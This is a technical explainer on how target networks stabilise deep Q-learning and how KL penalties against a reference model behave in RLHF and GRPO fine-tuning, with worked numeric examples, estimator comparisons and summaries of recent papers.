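DQN has all three ingredients, since its replay buffer holds data from many older policies. In practice, DQN usually does better than the example suggests. *Deep RL 1* reports that van Hasselt and colleagues (2018) rarely saw values diverge without limit. More often, the values exploded early in training and later recovered.

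### When a delay helps

If we add a weight u, so that state 1 still has the value w but state 2 has the value 2w + u, the model can represent any pair of values. A full fit then reproduces its targets exactly, so each refresh applies the Bellman equation exactly and multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

With K = 1, training on both states equally still diverges at γ = 0.99. Raising w to fit state 1 also raises state 2 by twice as much. State 2's own target rises with it, so the gap that should correct the mistake is only 1% of the value. When the target stays fixed, the unwanted rise in state 2 opens a large gap, and later updates in the same period can close it. With a learning rate of 0.1 on half the squared gap, averaged over the two states, the outcome depends on K as follows:

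| Refresh period K | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | diverges |
| 30 | error halves about every 500 updates |
| 100 | error halves about every 5,800 updates |
| 1,000 | error halves about every 69,000 updates |

The delay needs to be long enough for the fit to correct its side effects, but any further delay costs time.

Lee (2026), in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, proves a general version of this result for linear models, whose values are weighted sums of fixed features. A refresh period of K = 1 gives ordinary Q-learning, and the method approaches fully fitted value iteration as K grows without limit. If the fully fitted process is stable and the learning rate is small enough for the fit itself to converge, then the method converges for every sufficiently long refresh period, reaching the exact solution of the model's version of the Bellman equation. The proof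 ignores sampling noise, though Lee describes how standard methods could add it.

Stability is harder to define when the agent has several actions, because the best action can change during training, and each change switches the update to a different matrix. Lee therefore uses the joint spectral radius, the fastest long-run growth rate that any sequence of these matrices could produce. A radius below 1 guarantees convergence, but a run with a radius above 1 may still converge if it never follows the worst sequence.

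The same condition covers target networks that follow the online network through an EMA. If the fully fitted process is stable, training converges for every η close enough to 1, except η = 1 itself, where the target is frozen. If the target moves after each online update, training with a small enough η is stable whenever ordinary Q-learning is. This guarantee does not apply when the target moves before the update, because the target is then still one step old even at η = 0.

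Delay can also make a stable process unstable. Suppose there is again one weight, but state 2 has the value −2w and we train only on the first transition. A full fit multiplies w by −1.98, so w changes sign and grows in magnitude at every refresh. If each update instead closes 10% of the gap, the outcome depends on K. With K = 1, each update multiplies w by about 0.70, and training converges. With K = 4, a single refresh almost solves the problem, multiplying w by −0.025. From K = 11 onwards, the network follows its outdated target too far and training diverges. Lee notes that such cases are easy to find, and that an intermediate refresh period can fail when both extremes work, or work when both fail.

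A delay also stops helping if the learning rate becomes too small. Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, analysed nonlinear models that estimate the value of a fixed policy. They found that a target network with a fixed refresh period does not improve the conditions for convergence as the learning rate shrinks towards zero, because the online network barely moves between refreshes and the target network stays close to it. In the example with w and u, cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the shortest workable period from 21 to about 200.

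With a constant learning rate, a long enough period K can stabilise training that would otherwise diverge. Fellows and colleagues tested this on Baird's counterexample, a small problem designed to make off-policy learning with a linear model fail. With γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.01, training diverged for K = 1, 5 and 10 and converged for K ≥ 500.

The standard form of Baird's counterexample has more weights than states, so its model can fit any set of targets. It is therefore closer to the example with w and u than to the one with w alone. Lee cites a related result by Che and colleagues (2024), who showed that target networks combined with surplus weights can stabilise off-policy value estimates. Modern networks also have many weights, which may partly explain why DQN rarely diverges completely, although these networks do not fit their targets perfectly between refreshes.

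### Adding a penalty on the weights

If the fully fitted process is unstable, as in the example with w and 2w, no amount of delay guarantees convergence. In *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) therefore also changed the problem, adding ridge regularisation (a penalty on the squared size of the weights) and a target update with two projections that restrict where the weights can go. With these changes, they proved convergence for several linear off-policy algorithms that can otherwise diverge, including Q-learning.

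These algorithms converge to a regularised solution, which generally differs from the original one. With zero rewards the difference is easy to miss, because the correct weight is zero and the penalty also pulls the weight towards zero. If the two transitions instead give rewards of −0.98 and 0.02, the correct values at γ = 0.99 are 1 and 2, so w should be 1.

Train only on the first transition, and add a penalty λw² to the squared gap. A full fit gives

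w = (1.98w⁻ − 0.98) / (1 + λ)

This is stable only if λ is above 0.98, in which case w settles at −0.98/(λ − 0.98). With λ = 2, w is about −0.96, far from 1. Every penalty large enough for stability leaves w below zero. The example is deliberately harsh, since the agent never trains on half of the problem, but it shows that convergence alone is weak evidence that the values are right.

Fellows and colleagues criticised this shift and proposed regularisation that vanishes when the online and target networks agree. One component penalises the distance between the two networks' weights instead of the weights' distance from zero. This penalty is zero at any resting point, so it does not change the possible solutions. Language-model training uses the same idea when the anchor is a moving copy of the model.

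The example with w and 2w contradicts their conclusion that this regularisation, with a suitable learning rate and refresh period, gives stability in any environment. With zero rewards and a distance penalty of strength λ, a full fit multiplies w by (1.98 + λ)/(1 + λ), which is above 1 for every positive λ. The penalty preserves the solution, but it only slows the movement away from it. The further term in their complete regulariser, which swaps the roles of the two networks, does not help here either. Their proof requires that full fits shrink errors and that the inner loss curves upwards, and no setting of the regulariser achieves both in this example.

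### How long to wait between refreshes

Even when training is stable, K involves a trade-off. Weissmann and colleagues analysed it for Q-learning with a table, where a full fit to the average target always shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ. Let E(n) be the largest error after n refreshes, and let δ(n) be the error left over from fitting the target imperfectly in that period. They proved that, on average,

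E(n+1) ≤ γE(n) + δ(n)

If the fitting error δ is the same in every period, applying this repeatedly leads to a floor of δ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, the floor is 100δ, so even small fitting errors matter.

The fitting error comes from random rewards and transitions. In their analysis, the learning rate falls within each period, so a longer period averages over more samples and the fitting error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. Halving the floor takes a period four times as long. But each refresh shrinks the existing error by a factor of about γ at best, however many samples it used. Shorter periods therefore reduce the error faster at first, because they allow more frequent refreshes, but leave it at a higher floor.

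Without noise, a delay has no benefit in a table. Lee's formula for this case applies when every entry is updated at once. By this formula, with a learning rate of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the error halves about every 690 updates when K = 1 and about every 6,900 when K = 100. A target network can help by averaging out noise, as in the table, and by letting the network correct its own side effects, as in the example with w and u, but the best K for one purpose may not suit the other.

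The best period K also changes during training. Later refreshes shrink early errors but not those made in the last period, so precision at the start is mostly wasted. Weissmann and colleagues found that K should grow geometrically, roughly as γ^(−2n/3) after n refreshes, to reach a given accuracy with the fewest samples. At γ = 0.99, this means doubling K about every 100 refreshes.

In a comparison with fixed periods of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 on the grid world, using 50 random seeds, only the growing schedule both learned quickly and kept improving. The theoretical saving over the best fixed period is only a logarithmic factor, but the practical saving may be larger because nobody knows the best fixed period in advance. Growing periods also made DQN more stable on Lunar Lander when the initial period was short, and did no harm when it was long.

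The outright failures with K = 1 came from overestimation at the start of training. Q-learning takes the maximum over several noisy estimates, which tends to select ones that are too high, and a large constant learning rate made this error severe. A smaller learning rate might therefore have solved part of the problem without a target network.

The proof assumes that the values are stored in a table and that every state and action keeps appearing in the data. The Lunar Lander runs used plain gradient descent instead of the more common Adam optimiser. Weissmann and colleagues also suggest refreshing the target as soon as the fitting error falls below a threshold, instead of after a set number of updates. But no such rule can guarantee convergence for networks. In the w and 2w example, the values diverge even though the fitting error is zero at every refresh.

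### Learning without a target network

A target network slows learning even when it works. With one-step targets, a reward's effect on the value estimates moves back only one state per refresh. The estimate for a state 20 steps before the reward therefore takes about 20 refreshes to reflect it, or 20,000 updates with K = 1,000. The second copy of the network also takes up memory. Both drawbacks are reasons to look for other ways to stabilize training.

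PQN (Gallici et al., 2024) uses neither a target network nor a replay buffer. It relies on layer normalisation (LayerNorm) and an ℓ2 penalty, and collects fresh data from many copies of the game at once. *Priors Matter* (2025), a study of uncertainty in deep Q-learning, credits Gallici and colleagues with showing that LayerNorm stabilises deep Q-learning in theory and visibly helps in practice.

Unlike batch normalisation, LayerNorm rescales a layer's outputs separately for each input, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose the network represents state 1 by a list of numbers f and state 2 by 2f, which gives values of w and 2w. After LayerNorm, the two lists are almost identical, so both states have almost the same value. A full fit then multiplies that value by about γ instead of 2γ, so training is stable.

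The argument extends to any two states whose normalised representations have the same length. Suppose an update changes only the final layer, to reduce the gap for a single transition. The update raises the prediction in proportion to the squared length of the first state's representation. The dot product of two vectors of equal length is largest when they are identical, so the target rises by at most γ times as much as the prediction, and therefore never by more.

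This covers only one transition at a time and leaves out changes to the earlier layers, so LayerNorm alone does not guarantee stability. PQN's ℓ2 penalty helps with the remaining instability but, like the ridge penalty of Zhang and colleagues, it can change the solution.

Gallici and colleagues reported that PQN was competitive on Atari with Rainbow, an extended version of DQN that keeps the target network, and trained much faster than DQN. This is strong evidence that a deep Q-network does not need a delayed copy to learn well. But PQN also trains on fresh experience instead of a replay buffer full of old games. This makes its data much closer to on-policy, which weakens one part of the deadly triad, so the result does not show that LayerNorm alone can replace the delayed copy.

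Streaming methods go further by using each transition once, as it arrives, and then discarding it. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) builds on the approach of Elsayed and colleagues (2024) and uses a form of LayerNorm with no learnable weights. In its Atari, MinAtar and Octax experiments, the Q-network applies this normalisation after its first fully connected layer. The normalisation cancels any overall rescaling of that layer, which could otherwise let the network restore large differences in scale by learning larger weights.

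Some designs fall between the two extremes. Vincent and colleagues (2025) keep a separate target copy of only the output layer and share all the other layers with the online network. *Pseudo-Quantized Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robustness to Noisy Temporal Difference Error* (2026) describes this as a way to save memory. Because the shared layers keep changing, the targets still move between refreshes, and the theory of a fully fixed target does not apply directly.

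Target-free methods look most attractive when a fast simulator can supply plenty of fresh data. When data is hard to collect, as with a robot, there is more reason to reuse old data, which makes learning more off-policy and strengthens the case for a delayed target.

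## RLHF and GRPO: a penalty for leaving a frozen reference model

DQN refreshes its target network because newer value estimates should be better than older ones. RL fine-tuning of a language model usually keeps the reference model frozen because developers already trust much of its behaviour.

Two common methods rely on such a copy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses a person would prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average reward for the group. The two methods usually put the KL penalty in different parts of the computation, which changes the direction and size of its gradient.

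### The objective and its optimum

Write π for the model in training, π_ref for the frozen reference and R for the reward. The objective is

J(π) = E[R] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E averages over responses sampled from π. The coefficient β sets the price of drift, so each nat of reverse KL cancels β units of reward. The policy that maximises J is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where y is a response and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this formula for R and substituting the result into the objective gives

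J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* scores higher than any other policy.

Suppose the reference model complies with a harmful request 1% of the time and otherwise refuses, and a faulty reward model gives compliance a reward of 1 and refusal 0. The optimum multiplies the odds of compliance, which start at 1 to 99, by exp(1/β). With β = 1, the factor is 2.7 and the model complies about 2.7% of the time. With β = 0.2, the factor is 148 and it complies 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the factor is 22,026 and it complies 99.6% of the time.

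The penalty discourages compliance but doesn't forbid it, because the penalty is bounded. A model that always complies is log 100, or about 4.6 nats, from this reference. At β = 0.1 the penalty is therefore 0.46, while the reward for compliance is 1.

A safer reference model adds only a little protection, because the penalty grows with the logarithm of how rare the behaviour was. The optimum reaches 50% compliance at β = 0.22 if the reference complies 1% of the time, and at β = 0.07 if it complies once in a million times. Making the reference 10,000 times safer therefore lets a developer lower β by only a factor of three before compliance reaches 50%. The optimum rules out only responses that have zero probability under the reference, and a standard language model gives every token some probability.

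The penalty preserves variety. If two responses earn the same reward, their relative odds at the optimum are the same as in the reference model, so a model that had many equally rewarded ways of refusing keeps them in the same proportions. Without a penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this collapse would happen even with a perfect reward function and perfect exploration.

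Korbak and colleagues read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(R/β) is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior, which training approximates by minimising KL(π ‖ π*). In the example with β = 0.1, the reward counts as evidence of 22,026 to 1 in favour of compliance, which outweighs a prior of 99 to 1 against it. If the reward model is wrong, the calculation combines a sensible prior with bad evidence, and β sets how much weight that evidence gets. They acknowledge that their account so far gives little guidance on choosing β.

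They also describe a target that forbids some responses outright. To stop a dialogue system from ever cursing, one can set the probability of every response that contains a curse to zero and rescale the rest. For the harmful request, such a filter gives 0% compliance whatever the reward. But it requires a way to recognise the forbidden responses, while a KL penalty requires only a copy of the old model.

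### Three estimates of the same divergence

The exact KL divergence between two language models is a sum over every possible response, which is far too many to compute. Training therefore estimates it from the responses that the model has just sampled. Let w = π_ref(y)/π(y) for a sampled response y. The researcher John Schulman described three estimators in a widely used blog post:

- K1 = −log w
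- K2 = ½(log w)²
- K3 = w − 1 − log w

K1 averages to the KL divergence by definition, but it is negative whenever the reference gives the response a higher probability than the trained model does. K3 adds w − 1 to K1. This term averages to zero, so K3 also averages to the KL divergence, but it is never negative. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives this property and K3's lower variance as the reasons for using K3 in GRPO. K2's average differs from the KL divergence, though the difference is small when the two models are close.

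If the model in the example has drifted to 99.9% compliance, the estimators give:

| Sampled response | Probability | K1 | K2 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 99.9% | 4.6 | 10.6 | 3.6 |
| Refusal | 0.1% | −6.9 | 23.8 | 982 |
| Average | | 4.59 | 10.6 | 4.59 |

Here K3 is far noisier than K1, because a rare refusal produces an enormous value. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that K3's advantage holds when the two distributions are close and can fail badly when they are not. Its larger objection is that an accurate estimate of the divergence need not have a useful gradient.

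### The two parts of the gradient

Let k be any of these estimates. The gradient of its average over the model's own responses is

∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k ∇log π]

The average can change because the number attached to each response changes (the first term) or because the model produces some responses more often and others less often (the second term). Automatic differentiation computes only the first term, because it treats the sampled responses as fixed text. This has the same effect as a stop-gradient on the sampling step, even though the code doesn't explicitly include one.

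Adding k to the loss therefore gives the gradient E[∇k]. Subtracting βk from the reward, with a stop-gradient on k, instead gives E[k ∇log π], because policy gradients treat the reward as a fixed score and adjust only the probability of each response. PPO, the RL algorithm used to train OpenAI's early RLHF model InstructGPT, conventionally uses K1 in the reward, while GRPO uses K3 in the loss.

For K1, the reference model drops out of ∇k because its weights are frozen, leaving only ∇log π. This averages to zero because the probabilities always add up to one, so their changes cancel. The second term is therefore the whole gradient. K1 gives an unbiased gradient of reverse KL when it is in the reward, but when it is in the loss it adds only noise and, on average, doesn't pull the policy toward the reference. Putting K1 in the loss is an easy mistake to miss because the KL divergence in the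 training log is still accurate. A developer who saw it rising might increase β, which would only amplify the noise.

For K3, the gradient of each sample is (1 − w)∇log π. The ∇log π term again averages to zero, and the −w∇log π term averages to the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π). Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, call this effect incidental, because it comes entirely from the w − 1 that K3 adds to reduce variance. Multiplying w − 1 by a constant λ would leave the average of the estimate unchanged but multiply the average gradient by λ.

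K3 in the reward keeps the other half of its gradient, which is the reverse-KL gradient minus the forward-KL gradient.

### How hard each version pulls

All of this can be worked out exactly for a policy with two outcomes. Let p be the probability of compliance, let q = 0.01 be the reference's probability, and let the trainable quantity be the logit, log(p/(1 − p)). Raising the logit changes the log-probability of compliance at a rate of 1 − p and that of refusal at a rate of −p. Averaging over the two outcomes gives the following gradients, where a positive number means that gradient descent makes compliance less likely:

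| Version | Average gradient | At p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward (reverse KL) | p(1 − p)[logit(p) − logit(q)] | 0.011 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| K3 in the loss (forward KL) | p − q | 0.989 |
| K3 in the reward | the first row minus the third | −0.978 |

The gradient of the reverse-KL penalty is tiny at p = 0.999, even though the model is almost as far from its reference as it can get. This gradient contains the factor p(1 − p), which shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain. The reward's gradient has the same factor, so the two still balance at the optimum described above. But a model that has become certain recovers slowly, even after a developer corrects the reward.

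The negative sign in the last row means that the penalty pushes the model further from its reference. The estimates for single responses show why. K1 is negative for a refusal, so subtracting it from the reward gives a bonus to a response that the model now produces too rarely. K3 can't be negative, and it is largest for these underproduced responses. When K3 is used in the reward, the penalty is 982 for a refusal and 3.6 for compliance.

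Sampled estimates of the 0.989 for forward KL are very noisy. The model complies in 999 samples out of 1,000, where the gradient of K3 is about 0.001, and refuses in the remaining one, where the gradient is about 988. If training samples 16 responses to this prompt, there is a 98% chance that none is a refusal. In that case K3 pulls the model back only about a fifth as hard as K1 in the reward does. Liu and colleagues show that the variance of K3's weight, 1 − w, equals the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance between the two models. Here the variance is about 979, which gives a standard deviation of 31. Training code often caps the size of each update, which would shrink the rare large corrections and leave the small ones unchanged.

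This also explains why Liu and colleagues call K3 in the loss too weak when the model overuses a response, even though its average pull in the example is 86 times as strong as K1's. They compare weights on individual samples, not averages. For a compliant response, the weight is 4.6 with K1 but only 0.99 with K3, whose weight can never exceed 1. For a refusal, the weight is −6.9 with K1 and −989 with K3.

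Even with exact gradients, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss lead to different optima. For forward KL, the reward and the penalty balance where p(1 − p) = β(p − q):

| β | Compliance at the reverse-KL optimum | Compliance at the forward-KL optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 90% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9999% | 95% |

Which direction of KL is safer depends on β. Reverse KL is better at keeping the bad behaviour rare when β is large, but forward KL is better at preserving refusals when β is small. Under forward KL, refusals survive at a rate of roughly β, whereas under reverse KL they vanish exponentially fast as β falls. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar finding by GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) that how many kinds of response survive depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and on the size of the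 rewards relative to the reference's probabilities.

### Corrected estimators

Another stop-gradient can recover the missing half of the gradient. The ratio r = π(y)/sg(π(y)) always equals 1, but its gradient is ∇log π. Multiplying any estimate k by r therefore leaves its value unchanged and gives it the gradient ∇k + k∇log π, which contains both halves. Zhang and Ba use this to build two estimators for the loss, K3⁺⁺ = r × K3 and K4 = r × sg(K1). Both give unbiased estimates of the reverse KL and its gradient.

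K2 in the loss needs no correction. Its gradient on each sample is log(π/π_ref)∇log π, the same as for K1 in the reward, so the gradient is correct even though the logged value is wrong. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) uses K2 − sg(K2) + sg(K3), which has the value of K3 and the gradient of K2. Another option is to put K3 in both the reward and the loss. In the two-outcome example, this adds −0.978 to 0.989 and gives the correct 0.011.

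These results assume that the responses come from the current model. Developers often generate a large batch of responses and make several updates from it, so later updates use responses from a slightly older policy. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies which weighting each version of the penalty needs to give the exact gradient in this case. For single tokens, the usual approach is to multiply the estimate by the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it.

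*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports multiplying K3 by this ratio in the loss for a large training run. Because the gradient flows through the ratio, the ratio corrects for older data and turns the forward-KL gradient into a reverse-KL one. DeepSeek made the change because, as in the example above, K3 puts enormous weight on tokens that have become much rarer than in the reference model, and the resulting noise can build up and make training unstable.

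The noise gets worse if K3 is computed over a whole response at once. If the trained model's log-probability is lower than the reference's by 0.02 nats per token, the difference over a 1,000-token response is 20 nats. Then w is about 485 million, while K2 is only 200. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) adopts K2 for this reason. The paper is about diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at a time. In its Sudoku tests, stable learning depended on the choice of estimator.

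### Whole responses and single tokens

A response usually has hundreds or thousands of tokens, and its log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Let ρₙ be the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability for token n to the reference model's. The true gradient of reverse KL for the whole response multiplies ∇log π for token n by the sum of ρ from token n to the end. The sum excludes earlier tokens because token n cannot affect them. A token-level penalty multiplies ∇log π for token n by ρₙ alone.

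The difference matters when an early choice leads to drift later. Suppose a model begins half its responses with a calculation, as often as its reference does, but its calculations have drifted by 10 nats in total while its direct answers haven't drifted at all. At β = 0.1, a sequence-level penalty subtracts one unit of reward from every response that begins with a calculation, so it discourages the model from starting one. A token-level penalty acts only on the later tokens, so it doesn't discourage that choice.

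Putting K1 in the reward and summing it over the response gives the sequence-level KL gradient. Putting K3 in the loss gives a forward-KL gradient at each token, but the text before each token comes from the trained model, whereas a true forward KL for whole responses would use text from the reference. Tang and Munos conclude that the combined update is not the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses. GRPO's penalty therefore differs from the textbook objective in the direction of its KL and in how it attributes drift to individual tokens.

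### What happens in training

Tang and Munos first tested each version of the penalty alone, with no reward, on a policy over 100 possible outcomes that started away from the reference. With K1 in the loss, the divergence grew, probably because noise moved the weights at random. K3 in the loss reduced the divergence, but more slowly than the correct gradient. When they added a reward, the policy trained with K3 in the loss settled at the forward-KL optimum. A developer could run the no-reward test on any training code to check whether the penalty affects training or only appears in the log.

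They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on mathematics problems, with β = 0.001. For a given amount of drift, K3 in the loss gave about the same reward as the correct gradient, while K1 in the loss needed more drift to reach the same reward. The match between K3 and the correct gradient would be expected if the model stayed close to its reference, because forward and reverse KL are nearly equal for small changes. In the two-outcome example, both pulls are about 0.001 at 1.1% compliance.

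The estimators behaved differently when the models were far apart. In another experiment, Tang and Munos trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence, with no other reward. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while using K3 in the loss reduced it only a little. The sequence-level gradient worked better still. This shows that the sequence-level gradient is better at reducing sequence-level KL, but not that reducing it helps a model learn a task.

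Shah and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, using fresh responses for each update and β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1:

| Version | Average gradient | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | sequence-level reverse KL | stable |
| K3 in the loss | token-level forward KL | stable |
| K1 in the loss | zero | often unstable |
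| K3 in the reward | reverse KL minus a forward-KL term | partial or complete collapse at every β |

With K1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1, but the paper's text and a figure caption disagree about the values in between. An irregular pattern like Llama's makes sense if the term adds only noise, since noise may destabilize one run and not another. The collapses with K3 in the reward fit the sign error in the two-outcome example.

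Shah and colleagues then tested the two stable versions on new problems. At β = 0.05, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss on every test. For Qwen, the average relative improvement was larger outside the training domain, with 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions compared with 6.21% on mathematics. For Llama, it was larger on mathematics, with 15.94% compared with 3.65% on the science questions.

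They attribute the advantage to the unbiased gradient. In a further test with Qwen at β = 0.1, using K3 in both the reward and the loss also beat using it in the loss alone. This is good evidence that the gradient matters more than the choice of estimator. But all the unbiased versions share the same target, sequence-level reverse KL, so the test can't separate the benefit of being unbiased from that of the target.

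Comparing the versions at the same β is also misleading, because the same β restrains the model by a different amount in each. In the two-outcome example, β = 0.1 allows 99.6% compliance under reverse KL and 90% under forward KL. In these experiments a lower β gave better scores, so K3 in the loss may have done worse partly because it restrained the model more. Consistent with this, Shah and colleagues found that K3 in the loss kept the forward KL lower, although they say this does not directly explain the difference in performance. A comparison at equal drift, like that of Tang and Munos, would avoid the problem.

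Shah and colleagues also ran experiments in which copies of the model that were several updates old generated the responses, which speeds up large training runs. They trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, a number puzzle, with β = 0.005. Training was unstable without a penalty, but both K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss stabilised it. No version of the penalty has an unbiased sequence-level gradient on such old data, so a penalty can evidently help even when its gradient is biased.

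### The case for token-level penalties

Zhang and Ba reach nearly the opposite conclusion about where the penalty belongs. They accept that a sequence-level penalty in the reward matches the stated objective, but argue that reasoning models should have a token-level penalty in the loss. Reasoning models write very long responses, so a sequence-level penalty penalizes an early token for how far thousands of later tokens diverge from the reference model. When the reward reliably checks the answer, there is also less reason to discourage a line of thought merely because it leads to text that is unlikely under the reference model.

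Their main evidence comes from training Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions with a search engine. Averaged over seven sets of questions, the model scored 5.9% before RL, 31.2% after GRPO and 10.6% after WARP, which uses a sequence-level penalty. That penalty may not be the only cause of the gap, because WARP also measures it from an EMA anchor instead of a frozen one. The moving anchor is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since adding one to GRPO raised its score to 34.8%, but it might interact badly with a sequence-level penalty.

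The strength of the penalty is another possible confound. Zhang and Ba use β = 0.001 for their own method and average the penalty over tokens. If a model drifts by 0.01 nats per token over 1,000 tokens, the average is 0.01 but the sum is 10, so a sequence-level penalty with the same β would be 1,000 times larger. An overly strong penalty could by itself explain why WARP barely improved on the starting model. PPO scored 30.3% in the same comparison. If that run put K1 in the reward, as is usual, this placement does not by itself prevent learning.

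Another of Zhang and Ba's experiments is more informative about K3. They replaced the sampled estimate with one that computes forward KL exactly over the reference model's 32 most likely tokens and samples only the rest. With the same EMA anchor, the average score rose from 34.8% to 42.3%. Both versions pull in the forward direction on average, so much of the gain probably comes from removing noise, although the new version also used half the learning rate. In the two-outcome example, an exact calculation would give a pull of 0.989 at every update, even when no refusal is sampled.

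The reverse-KL version of this estimator reached 36.4%. It caught up, at 42.5%, when Zhang and Ba added a term that moves some probability away from the most likely tokens. This suggests that forward KL helped mainly by keeping the model's choices varied. The direction of GRPO's penalty may therefore be useful for some tasks, even though it is accidental and differs from the stated objective.

The two groups' results don't directly contradict each other. Shah and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens in their main experiments and used penalties at least 50 times larger by nominal β, which should make the direction of the pull matter more. A fair test would train the same model on the same long tasks, change only the form of the penalty, and tune each version to the same amount of drift. It would also measure refusals, since both groups tested only how well the models answered questions.

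DeepSeek's approach falls between the two positions because it puts a penalty on each token in the loss but uses a reverse-KL gradient. *DeepSeek-V3.2* also reports that the best penalty strength varied by domain, and that a weak penalty, or none, could work better for mathematics.

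## Moving, resetting or dropping the reference model during RL

A frozen reference suits training that should change a model only slightly, but RL that teaches a model to reason for thousands of tokens should change it a great deal. The penalty for diverging from the reference then limits the intended changes as well as the unwanted ones. Developers have responded by letting the reference follow the model, occasionally resetting it to a recent copy of the model, or removing the penalty.

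### Why a frozen reference became a burden

The optimum under the standard objective is the reference model's distribution multiplied by exp(R/β) and rescaled. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the reference therefore shapes the result however long training lasts. This matters most when the reference rarely does what training should teach. Suppose a useful problem-solving method has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference and earns a reward of 1, while everything else earns 0. At β = 0.1, the optimal model uses that method only about 2.2% of the time. The penalty keeps rare harmful behaviours rare in the same way, because it depends on how unlikely a behaviour was under the reference and not on whether the behaviour is good.

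Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, studied this problem in distilled models, which are small models that learn by imitating larger ones and tend to lose rare behaviours. In both a toy problem and the SmolLM2 family of language models, models that were distilled before preference training earned lower rewards than models trained in the opposite order. The penalty is only part of the explanation, since RL also has little to reinforce when a model almost never tries a behaviour. Moving the reference model would remove the obstacle created by the penalty, but RL would still have too few examples of the behaviour to reinforce.

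*Scaling Up RL* (NVIDIA, 2025) reports a different problem, from about 16,000 GPU-hours of RL on a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The KL term can come to dominate the loss and shrink the updates, even though β was only 0.0001. The size of the KL term is weak evidence by itself that it shrinks the updates. GRPO scores each response against the average of its group, which makes the reward part of the loss close to zero by construction, so the KL term can make up most of the loss without contributing most of the gradient.

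The scores are more convincing evidence. Performance on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply when NVIDIA simply extended its first run, but validation scores kept improving when it replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model and resumed with the same settings. NVIDIA also cleared the optimiser's running statistics at each reset, though, so the new reference may not account for all of the improvement.

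Keeping a reference model also takes compute and memory. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that the model must process every sampled response in full. At two bytes per weight, a second copy of a 32-billion-parameter model needs 64 GB.

### An anchor that follows the model

The EMA anchor came to language models through preference training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, but it measures the model's changes against a reference. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) introduced TR-DPO, which either updates this reference as an EMA or replaces it with the current model at fixed intervals. WARP uses an EMA anchor in RLHF, and Zhang and Ba use one in GRPO.

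Zhang and Ba also work out how the model and its anchor move together. Consider a single direction in the space of weights. Let θ be the model's position, δ its lead over the anchor, α the learning rate and g the gradient of the reward. Let λ measure how strongly the model's outputs respond to movement in this direction. For small leads, the KL divergence is about ½λδ², so the penalty pulls back with strength βλδ. Each update then gives

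θ(t+1) = θ(t) + αg − αβλδ(t)

δ(t+1) = (η − αβλ)δ(t) + αg

In the second equation, η appears because the anchor closes a fraction 1 − η of the gap at each update. If g and λ stay constant and the process is stable, the lead settles where δ(t+1) = δ(t), which gives

δ = αg / (1 − η + αβλ)

Substituting this into the first equation gives the model's steady speed:

speed = αg(1 − η) / (1 − η + αβλ)

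With a frozen anchor, η = 1 and the speed is zero. The model comes to rest at a distance of g/(βλ) from the reference, where the penalty balances the reward. With η below 1, the speed is positive. The penalty slows the model, but the model keeps moving as long as the reward pushes it in the same direction.

Suppose αβλ = 0.01 and η = 0.99. The speed is then αg × 0.01/0.02, half of what it would be without a penalty. The table gives the distance from the starting model, measured in unpenalised updates:

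| Anchor | After 100 updates | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 63 | 100 | 100 |
| Reset every 1,000 updates | 63 | 100 | 1,000 |
| EMA, η = 0.99 | 72 | 525 | 5,025 |
| No penalty | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

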